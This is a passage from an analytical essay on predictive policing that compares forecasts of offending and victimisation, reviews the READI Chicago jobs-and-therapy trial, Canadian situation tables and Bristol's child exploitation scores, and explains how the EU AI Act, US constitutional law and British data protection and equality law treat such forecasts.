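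A missed case can end in a death, whereas a man whom police wrongly flag loses only some freedom, as supporters of early action point out. But police would make the second mistake far more often. By the estimate above, the homicide scale would flag about 1,600 couples for each killing. If the women in those couples reported further harm at only the rate found in low-risk cases, about 220 would do so. Protecting this group could therefore prevent mostly assaults, not homicides. Preventing 220 assaults could justify regular checks on the women and clear warnings to the men. It would be much harder to justify putting electronic tags on all 1,600 men, because nearly 1,400 of them would not be reported again.

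Tags could still be right for some of them. A man whom three women have separately accused of strangling them differs from a man with one disputed complaint, even if a model gives both the same score. Before imposing anything severe, police should have to show a court what each man has done. In an emergency they may have to act first, but the hearing should follow within days. Police using VioGén must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, and a man who has lost his home because of a forecast has a similar claim to a quick review.

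## Does it help to give the forecast to social services instead of police?

Protecting a woman from a known abuser may take an arrest or a court order, so police cannot easily hand that work to anyone else. But a man at risk of being shot by an unknown attacker may need a job, a flat in another neighbourhood or a truce with a rival group, none of which requires the police.

Susser therefore proposes giving predictive tools to social workers, counsellors and job placement officers. He grants that police officers spend much of their time helping people, but their basic function is public safety, and they may use force to secure it. Police see a person on a risk list as a possible threat to the public, while a social worker, whose duty is mainly to the individual, sees someone who may need help.

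Giving the forecast to a job programme instead of police also shifts the burden of mistakes from the flagged man to the public. Susser doesn't think police can get the same result by bringing a social worker along, as they often did on Chicago's home visits, because the visitors still stressed deterrence and harsher punishment.

### A programme that kept its list from the police

The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, or READI Chicago, came close to what Susser proposes. Heartland Alliance, an anti-poverty charity, ran it with local organisations in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, reported in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (2023).

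The programme found men in three ways. An algorithm searched police records for those at highest risk. Outreach workers, many with backgrounds like the participants' own, asked men ten questions on topics such as gang membership, housing and recent arrests, then nominated those they thought were in danger. The third route was for men leaving prison or jail.

The algorithm, an earlier relative of the Chicago shooting model, predicted whether someone would be the victim of a violent gun crime or be arrested for one within 18 months. These were nearly the same outcomes as in "party to violence", although 91 per cent of the events it predicted were victimisations. The researchers knew that arrests might reflect police bias, but accepted the risk because a man wrongly flagged would get a job offer. Susser's argument holds up well here. A score that combined both outcomes did serious harm in Chicago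 partly because the people reading it could prosecute, whereas READI's outreach workers could not.

The police gave information to the researchers, but the researchers never gave the police the algorithm, anyone's score or the names of the men in the study. Outreach workers received names and details that were already public, but no scores. At first the workers got only each man's name and age, which made many of the men almost impossible to find. The researchers later added police photographs and the places of recent arrests, and eventually sent staff to a courthouse to look up home addresses and court dates.

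Because the researchers would pass on only public information, the algorithm could refer only men with an adult arrest since 2014. It could not refer someone who had been shot but never arrested, however high his risk. The separation was also weaker for men leaving custody, because parole officers nominated some of them and so knew who might be taking part.

READI offered each man up to 18 months of paid work for 29.5 hours a week, starting at the minimum wage. Early jobs included cleaning parks and packing food. On three mornings a week, the men attended cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice the thoughts that lead them to act and to practise other responses. A man might learn to question his assumption that a stranger's stare was a threat. Each man also got a $25 gift card for each session, transport to work, and referrals for housing, drug treatment or legal help.

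Bringing these men together was dangerous. Outreach workers sometimes had to negotiate truces between participants from opposing groups, and there were fights and a few incidents of gun violence at the programme's sites.

### What the trial found

Whenever places opened up, the researchers took about twice as many names as there were places and randomly chose half to receive an offer. The other half formed the control group and could look for help elsewhere. The researchers assigned 2,456 men to the two groups this way between August 2017 and March 2020, when the pandemic ended recruitment early.

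When a man found by the algorithm was assigned to the control group, nobody contacted him. The researchers knew these men were in great danger and did not tell them. The best defence is that READI had too few places for everyone and nobody knew whether it worked, so a lottery was a fair way to allocate the places. This is a better defence of withholding the job than of withholding a warning, though a warning can be dangerous too.

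Over the next 20 months, the control group suffered 11 shootings and killings for every 100 men, 52 times the rate for Chicago as a whole.

Of the men who received an offer, 55 per cent started the programme, including 78 per cent of those referred by outreach workers, 60 per cent of those leaving custody and 37 per cent of those found by the algorithm. Outreach workers could not locate 14 per cent of the first 775 men on the algorithm's lists, and some of those they found were distrustful. Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 99 current and former participants for *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, and distrust came up often. Many had trusted nobody outside their immediate circle before they joined, and some described traumatic encounters with police.

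By comparison, about one person in five reportedly accepted help after a police home visit. The gap does not prove that men prefer social services to police, because READI also offered a wage.

The trial's main outcome was an average of three measures of serious violence: how often the men were shot or killed, how often police arrested them for shootings or homicides, and how often for other serious violence. An offer lowered this average by 0.027 standard deviations. Since only 55 per cent of the men with an offer took part, the estimated reduction among participants is 0.027/0.55, or about 0.049 standard deviations. The effect could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

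The results for the separate measures look more promising, especially for men referred by outreach workers. The p-values in this table are adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. A lower value means chance is a less plausible explanation.

| Measure over 20 months | All participants | Participants referred by outreach workers |
|---|---|---|
| Shot or killed | 12% fewer (p = 0.8) | 43% fewer (p = 0.08) |
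| Arrested for a shooting or homicide | 65% fewer (p = 0.13) | 79% fewer (p = 0.03) |
| Arrested for other serious violence | 11% more (p = 0.7) | Small, uncertain decline |

The 65 per cent fall in arrests amounts to 2.2 fewer for every 100 participants, or about 15 fewer arrests among the roughly 675 men who took part. Police solve so few shootings that these arrests are a small sample of what the men did. That should not bias the comparison as long as READI did not change a shooter's chance of getting caught, but it means luck could have had a large effect on the result.

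The financial case looks stronger than the main result. READI cost about $52,000 per participant, and Bhatt and colleagues estimate that it saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, roughly 4 to 18 times the cost. The lower figure includes only crimes in the data, while the higher one adds crimes that police probably never recorded or solved. The savings are statistically significant (p = 0.03 for the lower figure) even though the main outcome is not, because the financial estimate treats killings as far more costly than other crimes, while the main outcome gives the category that includes robbery arrests the same weight as the one that includes homicide arrests.

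Cities have to decide what to fund before the evidence is conclusive, and a programme with a good chance of preventing killings may be worth paying for. But a few more or fewer homicides could change the estimate a lot. Arnold Ventures helped fund the research, and its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI)*, emphasises the lack of a significant effect on serious violence overall.

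Longer-term results would help. Bhatt and colleagues planned to follow the men for 40 months, and Heller lists a study of READI's long-term effects on crime and health as work in progress. Grewal and colleagues still relied on the 20-month results when they published their interviews in November 2025. The interviews help to explain how the therapy might work, but the researchers found many former participants through outreach workers, who were more likely to have kept in touch with men who did well.

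The trial compared men who got an offer from READI with men who did not, so even a clear success would not have tested the part of Susser's proposal that compares social services with police. To learn which of them prevents more shootings, researchers would have to give half the names on the same list to social services and half to police.

### Who is in danger, and who can be helped?

Men found by the algorithm had a higher predicted risk than men referred by outreach workers, 14 per cent compared with 9 per cent. Yet the trial found clear benefits only in the outreach group. A man's risk and the good a programme can do him are different quantities:

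benefit = risk without the programme − risk with it.

The algorithm estimated only the first term on the right. In an invented city with 100 places to fill, choosing by risk alone could go badly wrong:

| | The 100 men at highest risk | The 100 men likely to benefit most |
|---|---|---|
| Shot without the programme | 14 | 9 |
| Shot with the programme | 13 | 5 |
| Shootings prevented | 1 | 4 |

Estimating benefit is harder than estimating risk because nobody can observe the same man both with and without the programme. Analysts need to compare people who were offered it with similar people who were not, preferably with the offer assigned at random. Heller and colleagues note that the people at highest risk sometimes benefit most, but by no means always. Risk still matters, because a programme can't prevent many shootings among men who are unlikely to be shot.

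An obvious explanation for the READI results is that outreach workers picked men who were ready to change. The workers told the researchers that they passed over men who were intent on revenge, preferred selling drugs, were afraid to leave their block or would not turn up sober. Police records contain little of this information.

But readiness cannot be the whole explanation. Among the men referred by outreach workers, the benefit appeared only in those whom the algorithm also scored above average. The others joined at about the same rate but seemed to gain almost nothing. The outreach group did not simply get more of the programme either, since men found by the algorithm, once they had started, often worked as many hours as outreach referrals with similar scores.

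Some of the difference may not be real. Because so few of the men the algorithm referred joined, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit to those who did. Outreach workers may also have found other help for their nominees in the control group, which would make READI look less useful for some of their referrals. Or they may have built closer relationships with men they already knew, although interviews with staff gave little sign of that. Bhatt and colleagues have no clear explanation and regard the comparison of these smaller groups as exploratory.

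The results suggest that a city might do best by asking outreach workers for names and then giving priority to the people they name who have high scores. This would use the algorithm to check the workers' judgement instead of replacing it.

Scoring people for readiness would also mean turning away some men in great danger because they seemed unlikely to cooperate. That may prevent the most shootings, but it is hard to reconcile with Susser's reason for preferring social services, which was their duty to each individual. READI partly addressed this problem by letting a man who refused its offer accept it later. Outreach workers often stayed in touch with him, and some took months to win a man's trust. A city that scored people once and never contacted the low scorers again would miss men who might have accepted later.

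### When police sit at the same table

READI kept police away from its list, but in Canada police help decide who needs support. According to Public Safety Canada (2015), professionals in Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, started the first "hub" in February 2011, using ideas from Glasgow. At hubs, which Ontario calls situation tables, police, teachers, social workers and addiction and mental health staff meet regularly to discuss people who may be at "acutely elevated" risk and to plan an intervention.

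A hub's forecast is usually the agencies' shared judgement rather than a model's output, but it has the same problem as Chicago's merged score because it groups possible offenders with possible victims. The Breach, a Canadian news outlet, describes the people discussed as those the agencies believe are at risk of becoming criminals or victims of crime.

The agencies have a good reason to pool what they know. A school may notice that a 15-year-old girl has stopped attending, a hospital may have treated her for an overdose, and police may have found her at the flat of a much older man. Each fact alone might prompt a phone call, but together they suggest that she needs help this week. Corley and Teare describe the hub's purpose as reducing risk quickly by meeting a person's immediate needs. VICE reported that many social service professionals consider the approach useful.

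The girl may see it differently. She told a nurse about the drugs so that the nurse could treat her, and now a police officer knows. Hubs in Saskatchewan and many in Ontario enter their cases in a shared database, which Public Safety Canada's *The Hub Model / Situation Table* describes as holding "de-identified information". Leaving out her name protects her from someone who searches the database later, but the officer heard her name at the meeting and may recognise her on the street.

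READI's participants could say no. Hubs, however, can intervene without consent if their members think a person is at high risk of harm, VICE reported. Since Hubs are supposed to intervene only when risk is acutely elevated, this exception could cover almost every case.

VICE reported that children aged 12 to 17 were the largest age group in Ontario's database in 2017, and that hubs had intervened with children as young as six. It also reported that hubs could use tools from a police analytics laboratory in Saskatchewan to assess people. If they did, police and social workers would receive a statistical forecast at the same time, with no rule about which of them should act on it.

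Oversight has been weak. Motherboard reported that Ontario's privacy commissioner had helped write guidelines on sharing information but had not formally assessed the hubs, and that the guidelines were not necessarily mandatory. The Breach later counted about 150 active hubs, with no provincial or federal oversight. It also obtained documents that it says show violations of children's privacy and missing data on race. Without those data, nobody can check whether hubs intervene more often with Indigenous or Black families than with others in similar trouble.

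The Breach's most serious claim is that the tables may have contributed to several deaths in Ontario. People at acute risk sometimes die whatever anyone does, so the deaths alone do not show that the tables were at fault. Canada's hubs have spread without a trial like READI's, even though they can impose more on people than READI does.

The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, has reviewed how situation tables might be relevant to its own work. A former prisoner might welcome help from several agencies at once, but he might also wonder whether what he tells an addiction counsellor could send him back to prison.

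### When social services have power too

In Bristol, England, the council and police combined their data to score children for their risk of exploitation. These scores forecast victimisation. The case for pooling data is much the same as in Canada, because the signs of exploitation are often scattered among schools, social workers and police.

An exploited child may also break the law. If a gang makes a 14-year-old boy carry drugs, a social worker can treat the drugs as evidence that adults are exploiting him, while a police officer can treat them as grounds for arrest. Both could use a high score to find him. Whether the score protects him depends on what the police are allowed to do with it and whether they agree to treat him first as a victim.

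Target variable bias can also limit which children such a model finds if analysts train it on cases that officials have already recognised. Suppose officials recognise exploitation in girls who run away from home but treat boys who carry drugs as ordinary offenders. The model would give the boys low scores, and social workers would not know whom they were missing.

Giving the forecast to social services instead of the police would still leave some coercion. Social services can investigate parents and ask a court to remove their children. A mother may fear a social worker more than a police officer, because she could lose her child without anyone accusing her of a crime.

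This exposes a gap in Susser's proposal to give forecasts to people whose duty is to the individual, because a family contains several individuals whose interests can conflict. A child protection worker who learns that a boy is at high risk of harm at home will see the boy as in need and his father as a threat. READI's outreach workers avoided this conflict because they dealt with adults who could refuse, and they could take nothing from them except a place in the programme.

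A council could copy part of that arrangement by sending its scores to family support workers who can offer childcare, debt advice or a place at a youth club, and by forbidding anyone to open an investigation on the basis of a score alone. Parents could then accept help without having to prove that they were fit to raise their children. The council could not fully separate support from investigation, though, because a support worker who saw bruises on the boy's arms would have to report them. A mother who knew that might not let the worker in.

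## How does the law treat the two kinds of forecast?

A council that keeps its scores away from investigators can change that policy after a scandal. A law would bind it more firmly. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats the two kinds of forecast differently. It bans a few uses of artificial intelligence, sets conditions on others that it calls high-risk, and leaves most of the rest unregulated.

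The distinction was not there from the start. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed one high-risk clause for both forecasts. The final text separates them:

| Provision | What police predict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d) | That a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality | Banned |
| Annex III, point 6(d) | That a person will offend, based on more than that | High-risk |
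| Annex III, point 6(a) | That a person will become a victim of crime | High-risk |

### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the fullest official interpretation so far, but they are not binding.

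FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, breaks the ban into three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, introduces or uses an AI system.
2. The system assesses the risk that a person will commit a crime.
3. The assessment rests solely on profiling, on the person's personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

Profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour, finances or movements. Almost every person-based forecast fits that definition, so the ban's reach depends mostly on the word "solely".

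Suppose police feed housing, credit and vehicle records into a model, and it gives a 24-year-old man a high risk of committing burglary because of his debts, his car and the estate where he lives. The ban covers this forecast, and the Act's preamble lists debt, type of car and place of residence among its examples. Having an officer glance at the forecast would not make it lawful, because anything police add to the profile must be "real, substantial, and meaningful", as FPF reports.

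The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, if a neighbour had seen the young man climb out of a window with a stranger's laptop, a detective with that evidence could then use a model to help assess his part in the burglary.

The ban does not cover place-based forecasts, predictions of administrative offences, or systems used only for national security. A system used for both national security and ordinary policing must comply, but FPF points out that the Commission has not explained how to distinguish the two purposes.

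The Act may also exclude some crude scores. It covers only software that "infers" how to produce its outputs, under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A points formula written by officers, like the one in Los Angeles, probably doesn't meet that definition, so it may go unregulated even if it is worse than a carefully tested model that the Act covers.

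### Which forecasts the Act permits

Point 6(a) of *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI systems that police, or others acting for them, use to assess the risk of someone "becoming the victim of criminal offences". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) illustrate point 6(a) with examples.

Point 6(a) covers tools that assess the risk of domestic violence from police reports, victims' statements and social services records. It also covers tools that estimate whether someone is likely to become a victim of human trafficking, using signs such as age, missing documents, travel with an unrelated adult and links to high-risk industries. Developers can sometimes exempt a tool that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but never one that profiles people. Because these tools profile people, they are always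 high-risk, even if an officer reviews every score.

Tools that predict where people will become victims fall outside point 6(a), because they assess a place. The draft also excludes a system that rates the terrorist threat to a district of government buildings, since its rating applies to everyone there equally. This distinction could be hard to apply to a very small area, because a forecast of violence at a single family's home is effectively a forecast about that family.

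The European Commission's examples of permitted forecasts of offending come from later stages of criminal justice. Police may score young suspects in detention for their risk of reoffending, and probation officers, prisons and criminal courts may use similar tools. In the Commission's view, a detention or conviction provides the verifiable facts that a profile lacks.

A conviction makes such a forecast lawful but doesn't make it accurate. FPF describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The justice ministry told the service to adjust OxRec or stop using it.

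### What high-risk status requires

The duties are the same for both kinds of permitted forecast. For a score that predicts who will be shot, they would work roughly like this:

| Duty | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Risk management | The developer looks for ways the score could harm people, including foreseeable misuse, and reduces them |
| Data governance | The developer checks the training records for errors, gaps and bias |
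| Documentation and logs | The developer explains how the system works, and the system records its own use |
| Transparency | The developer tells police what the score means and where it is unreliable |
| Human oversight | Trained staff can question a score or override it |
| Accuracy and security | The system performs at an appropriate level, which the developer must state |
| Rights assessment | Police work out beforehand whom the system could harm and what they would do about it |
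| Registration | The developer and the police enter the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public |

Anyone seriously affected by a decision can also ask the police to explain what part the system played in it, although national law may limit this right.

These duties would have prevented some of Chicago's failures, such as the years without an evaluation. But the Act sets no minimum precision, so the invented town's model, which is wrong about nine flagged people in ten, could qualify. The duties also mostly concern the tool, so a police force could meet every one of them and still send a patrol car to someone who needed a flat in another neighbourhood.

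Police do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. These were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards developers need. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

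Systems already in service have longer to comply. The compliance company Modulos explains that they stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though any that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that adopted a victimisation forecast today and left its design unchanged could use it for more than three years without meeting any of the conditions meant to make it acceptable, although data protection law would still apply.

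The Commission is still preparing for the new dates. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the rights assessment, with comments open until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its guidelines on high-risk systems were also still a draft in early December, so the examples above could change. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

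### A "party to violence" score under the Act

Suppose police in an EU city buy a model like Chicago's, which gives each resident one probability of being involved in a shooting on either side. Three men each score 20 per cent. If the model reported the two risks separately, the law would probably treat them like this:

| | Forecast that he will shoot someone | Forecast that he will be shot |
|---|---|---|
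| Shot last year, never arrested | Banned | High-risk |
| On parole for a shooting | High-risk | High-risk |
| Arrested two years ago, never charged | Unclear | High-risk |

The police may forecast that the man who was shot will be shot again, but they may not forecast that he will commit a crime, because they have no evidence that he has committed any. The merged score combines the two forecasts, and nobody can remove the banned one from it.

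The developer might reply that the score is mainly about victims, like the one READI used. The Act does not say how much of a score has to concern offending before the ban applies, but the European Commission considers a system high-risk if its purpose includes a listed use, even if it has other purposes. If a court reasoned the same way about the ban, the city could not lawfully use the merged score on this man. This reading seems better, because otherwise any developer could escape the ban by adding some victims to the target variable.

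It is less clear how the law would apply to the man whom police arrested but never charged. His arrest shows that an officer once suspected him, perhaps wrongly. Even a conviction for burglary is evidence about that burglary, not about a future shooting. If any past arrest counted as a verifiable fact, the ban would hardly have applied to Chicago's list, because the police there scored only people they had arrested.

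It is also unclear how the law treats a score based only on a criminal record. The ban does not mention past crimes, although using a computer to predict someone's behaviour from their record is itself profiling. Point 6(d) does mention them, but so awkwardly that the Commission's draft seems to contradict itself. The draft first excludes scores based solely on past criminal behaviour from point 6(d), then treats assessing such behaviour as enough to make a system high-risk. If a court accepted the exclusion and also decided that the ban did not apply, police might be able to use such a score with no conditions under either provision. FPF assumes that whatever the ban does not cover is high-risk, which would be more sensible.

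The city could avoid most of these problems by training the model on gunshot victims alone. But a victim model like Chicago's also flags many people who later become suspects in shootings, so detectives might treat the list as a list of suspects. The ban covers using a system as well as selling it, so these detectives would arguably be breaking the law. This would be hard to prove because a log can record that an officer looked up a score but not what the officer concluded from it.

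Forecasts about a known abuser fit both provisions. The European Commission places under point 6(a) a tool that estimates the probability of repeated partner violence to help courts decide on restraining orders. It places under point 6(d) a court tool that estimates violent reoffending. Both tools could produce the same number about the same man. If he has a conviction, the classification hardly matters, because the duties are identical. If the only evidence is a complaint that he disputes, the forecast may be lawful only because it is classed as a victim forecast. This question might not arise for Spain's VioGén, which does not use machine learning and may not count as AI.

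### Why the law treats them differently, and whether it should

The main reason for the ban is the presumption of innocence. The law's preamble requires the state to judge people on their actual behaviour, and FPF connects this to the right to be presumed innocent in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. People forecast to become victims are not accused of anything, so lawmakers had less reason to prohibit victimisation forecasts.

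Their other reasons apply to both forecasts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 59*, another part of the preamble, cites the imbalance of power between police and the public, and the danger of surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. For victim tools, the Commission's draft adds unwanted welfare checks, damaged reputations, psychological harm and stigma. It also warns that police may withhold protection if they rely too much on a wrongly low score. These are good reasons to impose conditions but not a ban, which would also deprive people of tools that might protect them.

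Critics think the ban is too narrow. In 2022 Fair Trials, European Digital Rights and more than 40 other groups asked the EU to prohibit predictive policing altogether. Besides profiling, the European Parliament's 2023 position would have banned forecasts based on location or past criminal behaviour, but the final law does not ban these.

One of the Commission's examples supports the critics. Its draft describes a system that monitors online posts, sorts users by their language and contacts, and flags possible extremists. By the Commission's account, the system predicts "likely future behaviour" for law enforcement purposes, yet the draft treats it as high-risk under point 6(e), which covers profiling during investigations. The system may escape the ban because it flags an affiliation instead of estimating the chance of a particular crime, but a student whom police visited because of his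 posts would be affected in much the same way in either case.

The victim category is open to a different kind of abuse. Suppose a trafficking tool flags a 19-year-old woman at a bus station as a possible victim because she has no papers and is travelling with an older man. Officers take her aside to help her, but the same missing papers may also give them a reason to start immigration proceedings, and nothing in point 6(a) prevents this.

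The Act offers a partial remedy, because police must follow the developer's instructions for a high-risk system. If the instructions said that officers must never use a score against the person it describes, ignoring them would breach the Act. But the developer chooses what to write in the instructions, and a developer that wants to sell to the police may leave such a rule out.

A victimisation forecast given to social services, as Susser proposes, could fall outside point 6(a), which covers only work done by or for law enforcement. The European Commission looks at the task an authority performs rather than its title. A council that scored children so that family support workers could offer childcare might therefore face fewer duties than a police force using the same model, unless the council used the score to decide who received an essential public service.

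A forecast of victims could still break the AI Act's separate ban on some forms of "social scoring", in which authorities treat people badly because of a score drawn from their behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of an agency that profiles families to find children at risk, then removes children even when the parents have only missed a few doctor's appointments or collected traffic fines. A forecast made to protect a child can therefore be illegal because of how officials respond to it.

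### The United States

American law limits what police may do to a person far more than what they may predict about that person. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but a police analyst who calculates a person's risk score from existing records normally conducts neither a search nor a seizure.

An officer needs reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the officer must be able to point to specific facts suggesting that the person is committing a crime, has committed one or is about to. An officer needs probable cause to make an arrest, which is a stronger basis for believing that the person has committed a crime or is committing one.

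A risk score on its own is poor evidence of either. If a man has a 10 per cent chance of shooting someone this year, and the risk is the same every day, his chance of doing it today is about 0.03 per cent. An officer who also sees the outline of a gun under his coat has a much better case. Courts consider all the circumstances together, and they have not settled how much weight a score can add.

Police can often act on a forecast without having to defend it. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a traffic stop is lawful if the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's real motive. That is why the Border Patrol's partners look for a drifting car or an obscured number plate. Police also need no suspicion to follow someone in public or knock on a door. In Pasco County, the sheriff admitted that repeated visits had gone too far, but the admission covered only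 the deputies' conduct at the door and not the list used to choose whom to visit.

The law treats forecasts about victims in almost the same way. A high risk of being shot gives police no reason to suspect a man of anything, so they may not stop him on that basis. They also may not normally enter his home to protect him. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), police who feared that a man was suicidal had entered his house without a warrant and taken his guns. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that their role as "community caretakers" justified the entry. Officers may enter a home in an emergency, but a risk spread over a year does not qualify as an emergency.

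This approach usefully concentrates on the intervention, which is what most frightens people about a forecast, but it leaves a great deal unregulated. Prosecutors in Chicago could charge a man more heavily because police had once visited him, even if nobody had stopped or searched him. He would also find it hard to claim racial bias, because the Constitution's equal protection guarantee generally requires proof that officials meant to discriminate.

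A few laws limit the data and the forecasts themselves. A federal regulation allows police intelligence databases that receive certain federal grants to hold information about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. The rule does not usually cover ordinary arrest records, which most scores use. Some cities have set their own limits, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020.

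### Britain

The AI Act does not bind British police, and Britain has no ban of its own on predicting who will offend. Police forecasts must instead comply with laws on data and equality.

The Data Protection Act 2018 requires police to have a lawful and specific purpose for using personal data, to use no more than they need, and to assess high-risk projects in advance. Police must also, as far as possible, clearly distinguish data about suspects from data about people who are or may become victims. EU countries have the same rule under a 2016 directive. A merged score that labels people "party to violence" would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

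The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, raised this problem in 2018 after investigating the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix. The database did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from perpetrators, which confused the people who used it. The Commissioner found that the force had broken data protection law and ordered changes. But the Matrix had been running for years by then, so the changes came too late for many of the people on it.

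Data protection law also restricts some decisions made by computer alone, although Parliament loosened those restrictions in 2025. The restrictions rarely matter for risk scores, because an officer usually decides what to do about the person named.

Equality law can cover biases that nobody intended. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. A police force that adopted a risk score without checking it could be challenged on the same ground. But the duty is only to consider the effects, so a force may still decide to impose an unequal burden after properly considering it.

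The code on stop and search in England and Wales also limits police action. Officers generally may not search someone because of a previous conviction, or because people of a certain kind are supposedly more likely to offend. Offending forecasts rely on such records and generalisations, so the code would prevent many searches based on a score. It would not prevent police from visiting someone, putting them on a list or watching them more closely.

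Guidance fills some of the remaining gaps. In 2023 Britain's police chiefs agreed principles for using AI, which include transparency and a duty to explain results. The principles have no legal force, so someone who suspects that a police force has scored them still has to find a breach of an existing law.

These rules did not stop the Ministry of Justice from studying who will kill, and the AI Act probably would not have either, because it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke). If the ministry later applied such a model to people with convictions, the Commission's draft suggests that the forecasts would be classed as high-risk rather than banned, even if the model raised a man's score because he had been assaulted as a child.
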